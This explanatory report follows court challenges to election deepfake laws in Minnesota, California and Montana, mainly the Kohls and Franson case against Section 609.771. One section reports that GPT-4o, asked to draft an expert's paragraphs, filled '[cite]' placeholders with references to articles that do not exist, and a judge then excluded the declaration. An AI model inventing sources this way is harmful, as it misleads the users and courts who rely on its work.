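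The plaintiffs answered in March. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that X Corp. objected to "a government-imposed system for regulating certain political content". Kohls and the others defended the Section 230 ruling and argued that AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment. The latest step that is easy to find is a legal advocacy group's March 18 brief supporting the plaintiffs, described in WLF's *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026).

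The Ninth Circuit could uphold the ruling on Section 230 grounds alone. Kohls would keep his protection from AB 2655, but the court would not decide whether a state may restrict political deepfakes.

### The Montana order

Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* that in September 2026 a federal judge blocked Montana from enforcing its own election deepfake law against a former legislator and a political committee. The committee had added pride flags and preferred pronouns to candidates' photos in its flyers, and three candidates had filed complaints.

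The Montana case is connected to Kohls's partly because the same firm, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, represents the plaintiffs in both. In the institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen*, one of its attorneys cited the California win as a reason for confidence. In its brief, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) urged the judge to follow Mendez's August 29 judgment and a similar 2026 decision from Hawaii, and complained that Montana had never explained what was wrong with either.

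The Montana judge had the California ruling to consider but didn't have to follow it, because one district court's decision doesn't bind another. The judge's reasoning was similar. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the judge found that Montana had a compelling interest in protecting elections but had not tailored the law narrowly enough. This similarity doesn't show that the judge relied on Kohls's case, because speech laws often fail strict scrutiny for this reason.

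## Why did the Minnesota challenge go differently?

Kohls lost the first round in Minnesota because two courts decided the state's law didn't apply to his videos. California never disputed his standing to challenge AB 2839, which expressly covered unlabeled satire. Minnesota's Section 609.771 covers only fakes realistic enough to fool a reasonable person, and the judges thought the word "parody" in Kohls's titles would keep a reasonable person from being fooled. They also refused his co-plaintiff an urgent order because she waited too long to ask for one. As of early December 2026, no court in the case has ruled on whether the law is constitutional.

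### What the law makes a crime

Minnesota's legislature passed Section 609.771 in May 2023, in a bill that mostly dealt with fake pornography. Under the current text, in the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, sharing a deepfake is a crime if all of the following are true:

- The fake is "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it depicts speech or conduct" that never happened.
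- Making it depended substantially on technology, not on a human impersonator.
- The person sharing it knows it is a deepfake, or recklessly ignores the possibility.
- The person depicted did not consent.
- The person sharing it intends to injure a candidate or influence an election result.
- The sharing takes place within 90 days before a party's nominating convention, or after absentee voting has begun for a primary or general election.

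The 2023 version of the law applied during the 90 days before an election. The current time windows date from 2024. Both courts in Kohls's case described them as additions to the 90-day window, but the current text no longer contains that window. The difference doesn't matter for the Harris video, because Kohls posted it less than four weeks before the Democratic convention.

Most offenders face up to 90 days in jail, a $1,000 fine, or both. The five-year maximum that Kohls's lawyers often mention applies only to people already convicted under the same law in the previous five years. Prosecutors, the person depicted and an injured candidate can also ask a court to stop someone from sharing a deepfake. Unlike AB 2839, the law doesn't let ordinary viewers sue.

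The 2024 amendment added a penalty for candidates for state or local office. Those guilty of the crime forfeit the nomination or office, and can't later accept an appointment to that office or to many others. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute says this penalty "appears completely unique". The amendment also made convictions harder, since prosecutors must now prove at least recklessness. Previously, they only had to prove that the person should have known the item was a deepfake.

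The law has no exception for parody. Seaton, Dickey and colleagues (2025) told the appeals court in *Opening Brief of Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson* that legislators had considered and rejected a satire exception. The bill's chief House author had cited fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest as an example of the problem, saying that many people would believe them even if their maker was joking. A senator reassured fans of *Saturday Night Live*, but only on the grounds that the show uses human impersonators.

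### Mary Franson's repost

Kohls's co-plaintiff, state representative Mary Franson, had shared Musk's unlabeled copy of the Harris video on July 27, 2024. The two sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, and the prosecutor in Franson's home county on September 27, ten days after Kohls sued California. Kohls had come across the Minnesota law while preparing the California case.

Franson was a useful plaintiff because, unlike Kohls, she could lose her seat under the new penalty. But she had voted for the 2023 law, which passed the two houses by a combined 197 votes to 1. She said she supported the bill's provisions on fake pornography but opposed the election section that came with them. She also opposed the 2024 amendment.

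### The expert who cited invented articles

Ellison's office defended the law with statements from two academics. One was Jeff Hancock, a Stanford University communication professor who studies AI and misinformation. His declaration cited a 2023 journal article, "The Influence of Deepfake Videos on Political Attitudes and Behavior". The citation's link didn't work, and Kohls and Franson told the court that the article didn't exist, according to Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief*.

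Hancock admitted they were right. He had asked GPT-4o, a model available through ChatGPT, to draft paragraphs from his bullet points, in which he had typed "[cite]" as a reminder to add sources later. The law firm Dechert (2024) explained that GPT-4o replaced these reminders with invented references, which Hancock missed when he reviewed the draft. Two of the articles he cited did not exist, and he listed the wrong authors for a third.

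Ellison asked permission to file a corrected version of Hancock's declaration. Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused and excluded the original in her January 10, 2025 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Exclude*. She accepted that Hancock was an expert on the subject and had made an honest mistake. But he had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, and she wrote that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court." She was particularly troubled that Hancock normally checks the citations in his academic articles with reference software but had not done so for a court.

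Provinzino did not object to using AI for research, but she suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used it. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) describes a 2026 federal ruling that repeated the phrase about credibility and excluded a different expert's report over invented citations.

The episode embarrassed the state but had little effect on the result, because Hancock's testimony was about whether the law was constitutional and Provinzino didn't reach that question. She kept the statement of the state's other expert, Jevin West of the University of Washington, and it ended up helping Franson.

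### The January 2025 order

Provinzino denied the preliminary injunction the same day, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). She first considered standing. Nobody had prosecuted either plaintiff or threatened to, so they had to show that the law arguably covered what they posted and that they faced a credible threat of prosecution.

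The Supreme Court has described parody as speech that nobody could reasonably interpret as stating actual facts about a person. Provinzino concluded that such parody does not meet the "so realistic" test, so the law does not cover it even without a written exception.

She then looked at the two Kohls videos in the complaint, the Harris video and the imaginary phone call between Harris and Walz. Both had "PARODY" in their YouTube titles and carried YouTube's notice about altered content, as did several of his other videos. She decided that no reasonable viewer would mistake them for real recordings. Kohls therefore faced no threat from the law and lacked standing to challenge it.

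Franson had shared the Harris video without the title or the notice. The state argued that even without them, the video was too implausible to fool a reasonable person. Provinzino disagreed, quoting West's statement that deepfakes are often so realistic that users can't tell whether they are genuine. She added that Newsom, Klobuchar and Rob Weissman of Public Citizen had all considered Musk's copy realistic. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three knew the video was fake and were worried that it would fool other people. But Franson needed only an arguable case, which she had because the copy she shared was unlabeled.

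Franson also had to show irreparable harm, which in California had largely followed from the strength of Kohls's free speech claim. Provinzino instead relied on recent Eighth Circuit decisions that allow a judge to deny an injunction for unreasonable delay, even in a free speech case. She counted more than 16 months from May 26, 2023, when the governor signed the law, to October 11, 2024, when the plaintiffs asked for the injunction.

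Franson said she had not realized how much the law covered until late July 2024. Provinzino found that hard to believe because Franson had voted for it, and called the harm partly self-inflicted. The point about the vote seems harsh, since legislators often accept a bill that contains something they dislike.

Franson's lawyers had a better argument, which was about timing. In 2023 Minnesota had only local elections and a special election for one distant legislative seat, and nothing in the record showed Franson sharing realistic fakes about those races. Provinzino replied that the lawyers had raised the lack of elections too late, and that state and local elections were enough to bring the law into effect.

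### The Eighth Circuit's decision

A three-judge panel of the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, upheld the order on February 9, 2026. Chief Judge Steven Colloton, writing for the panel, agreed that Kohls's labeled videos were not deepfakes under the law.

Kohls argued on appeal that he also posted videos without a label. His lawyers, Seaton and colleagues, pointed to a July 30, 2024 post on X that contained the Harris video. The panel did not accept the argument because the lawyers had not given the trial judge any evidence of such posts. They explained that they had seen no need to, because the state had never argued that a label made a difference.

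Kohls also argued that the law hurt him by deterring people from sharing his videos, which would reduce his views and income. The panel pointed to the huge number of reposts and found that he had no evidence that anyone had held back or that he had lost income. The complaint mentioned Republicans who had "tamped down" their social media use, but no one who had declined to share a Kohls video. He needed evidence like Kelly Chang Rickert's account of the posts she held back in California.

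The panel agreed that Franson had standing and had waited too long. Colloton wrote that the 2024 amendment didn't excuse the delay because it changed only the timing and penalties, but the new penalty was the one that threatened her seat. He also wrote that the trial judge, Provinzino, had found that Franson was sharing content arguably covered by the law as early as 2021. But Provinzino had referred only to "fake memes", and Franson's lawyers say the 2021 post showed an imaginary Lego set of the January 6 Capitol riot. Nobody would mistake that for a recording of a real person. The panel's main point, that Franson had known about the law since May 2023, doesn't depend on that post.

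The Minnesota law remains untested partly because of the plaintiffs' strategy. They agreed to pause the case in the trial court during the appeal, and their lawyer told the panel that they wanted "guidance" on the First Amendment. Colloton answered that the court doesn't give guidance it doesn't need for its decision, and that the case could probably have reached a final ruling in the meantime. In California, Kohls won a final judgment against AB 2839 less than a year after filing his complaint.

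After the decision, Kohls can still offer new evidence that he has standing, and Franson can still seek a permanent injunction. The court would weigh her delay differently when considering that request. Meanwhile, Minnesota can keep enforcing the law, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported.

### How much protection a label gives

In March 2026 the plaintiffs asked all the Eighth Circuit's active judges to rehear the case. Schulman, Bednarz and colleagues (2026) argued in *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* that a written label can't change how realistic a video is. The legal definition does concern the recording itself and doesn't mention titles or disclaimers. The panel's reading is still reasonable for viewers who see the title, but Kohls's lawyers say many people watching on YouTube never see the disclaimer.

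Their stronger argument was about standing. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court let people challenge a speech law if it "arguably" covers what they intend to say. They argued in their petition that the panel had instead decided what the Minnesota law actually covers. The distinction matters because a person can be investigated, arrested or tried before a judge agrees that a video was legal, and the fear of that may be enough to keep someone from posting. The Liberty Justice Center (2026), a legal advocacy group, filed a brief supporting rehearing.

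The state argues that the law doesn't cover content a reasonable person wouldn't believe, so Kohls has nothing to fear. States United, which represents Ellison for free in the appeal, says the law targets "clearly deceptive" fakes. The county prosecutor also swore that he was not investigating anyone under the law and had no present plans to enforce it. Provinzino gave that statement no weight because it was not an official policy and the prosecutor could change his mind.

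Kohls is safer after these rulings, since two federal courts have said that his labeled videos are legal under Section 609.771. But federal courts don't have final authority over what a state law means. A Minnesota court could read it differently, and a politician depicted in a video could ask one to do so even if no prosecutor was interested. The state's filings also left some doubt about labels. According to Kohls's lawyers, the state had argued that a labeling rule would not be enough, because even labeled deepfakes could "undermine the credibility of authentic information".

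People who share an unlabeled copy like Musk's have less protection. Because the law requires knowledge or recklessness, a viewer who is completely fooled by the video and shares it may be innocent, while a fan who gets the joke and shares an unlabeled copy to hurt Harris could be guilty. That fan is hard to distinguish under the law from someone who wants others to believe the video.

### The hold and X Corp.'s lawsuit

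The Eighth Circuit denied rehearing. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute says the case is now on hold for possible coordination with X Corp.'s 2025 challenge to the same law.

Provinzino is also the judge in X's case. She paused X's constitutional claims during Kohls's appeal but let the company argue that Section 230 overrides the Minnesota law, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December 2025 she ruled that X lacked standing for that argument too, as MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reported. X had won on Section 230 in California, but Minnesota's law doesn't require platforms to remove or label anything. FindLaw explained that X had not shown it was likely to share deepfakes recklessly or try to influence an election.

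X has since amended its complaint. Ellison has asked Provinzino to dismiss the new version, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. No ruling on that request, or later order in Kohls's case, is easy to find. If X establishes standing, its lawsuit could produce the first decision on whether Section 609.771 violates the First Amendment.
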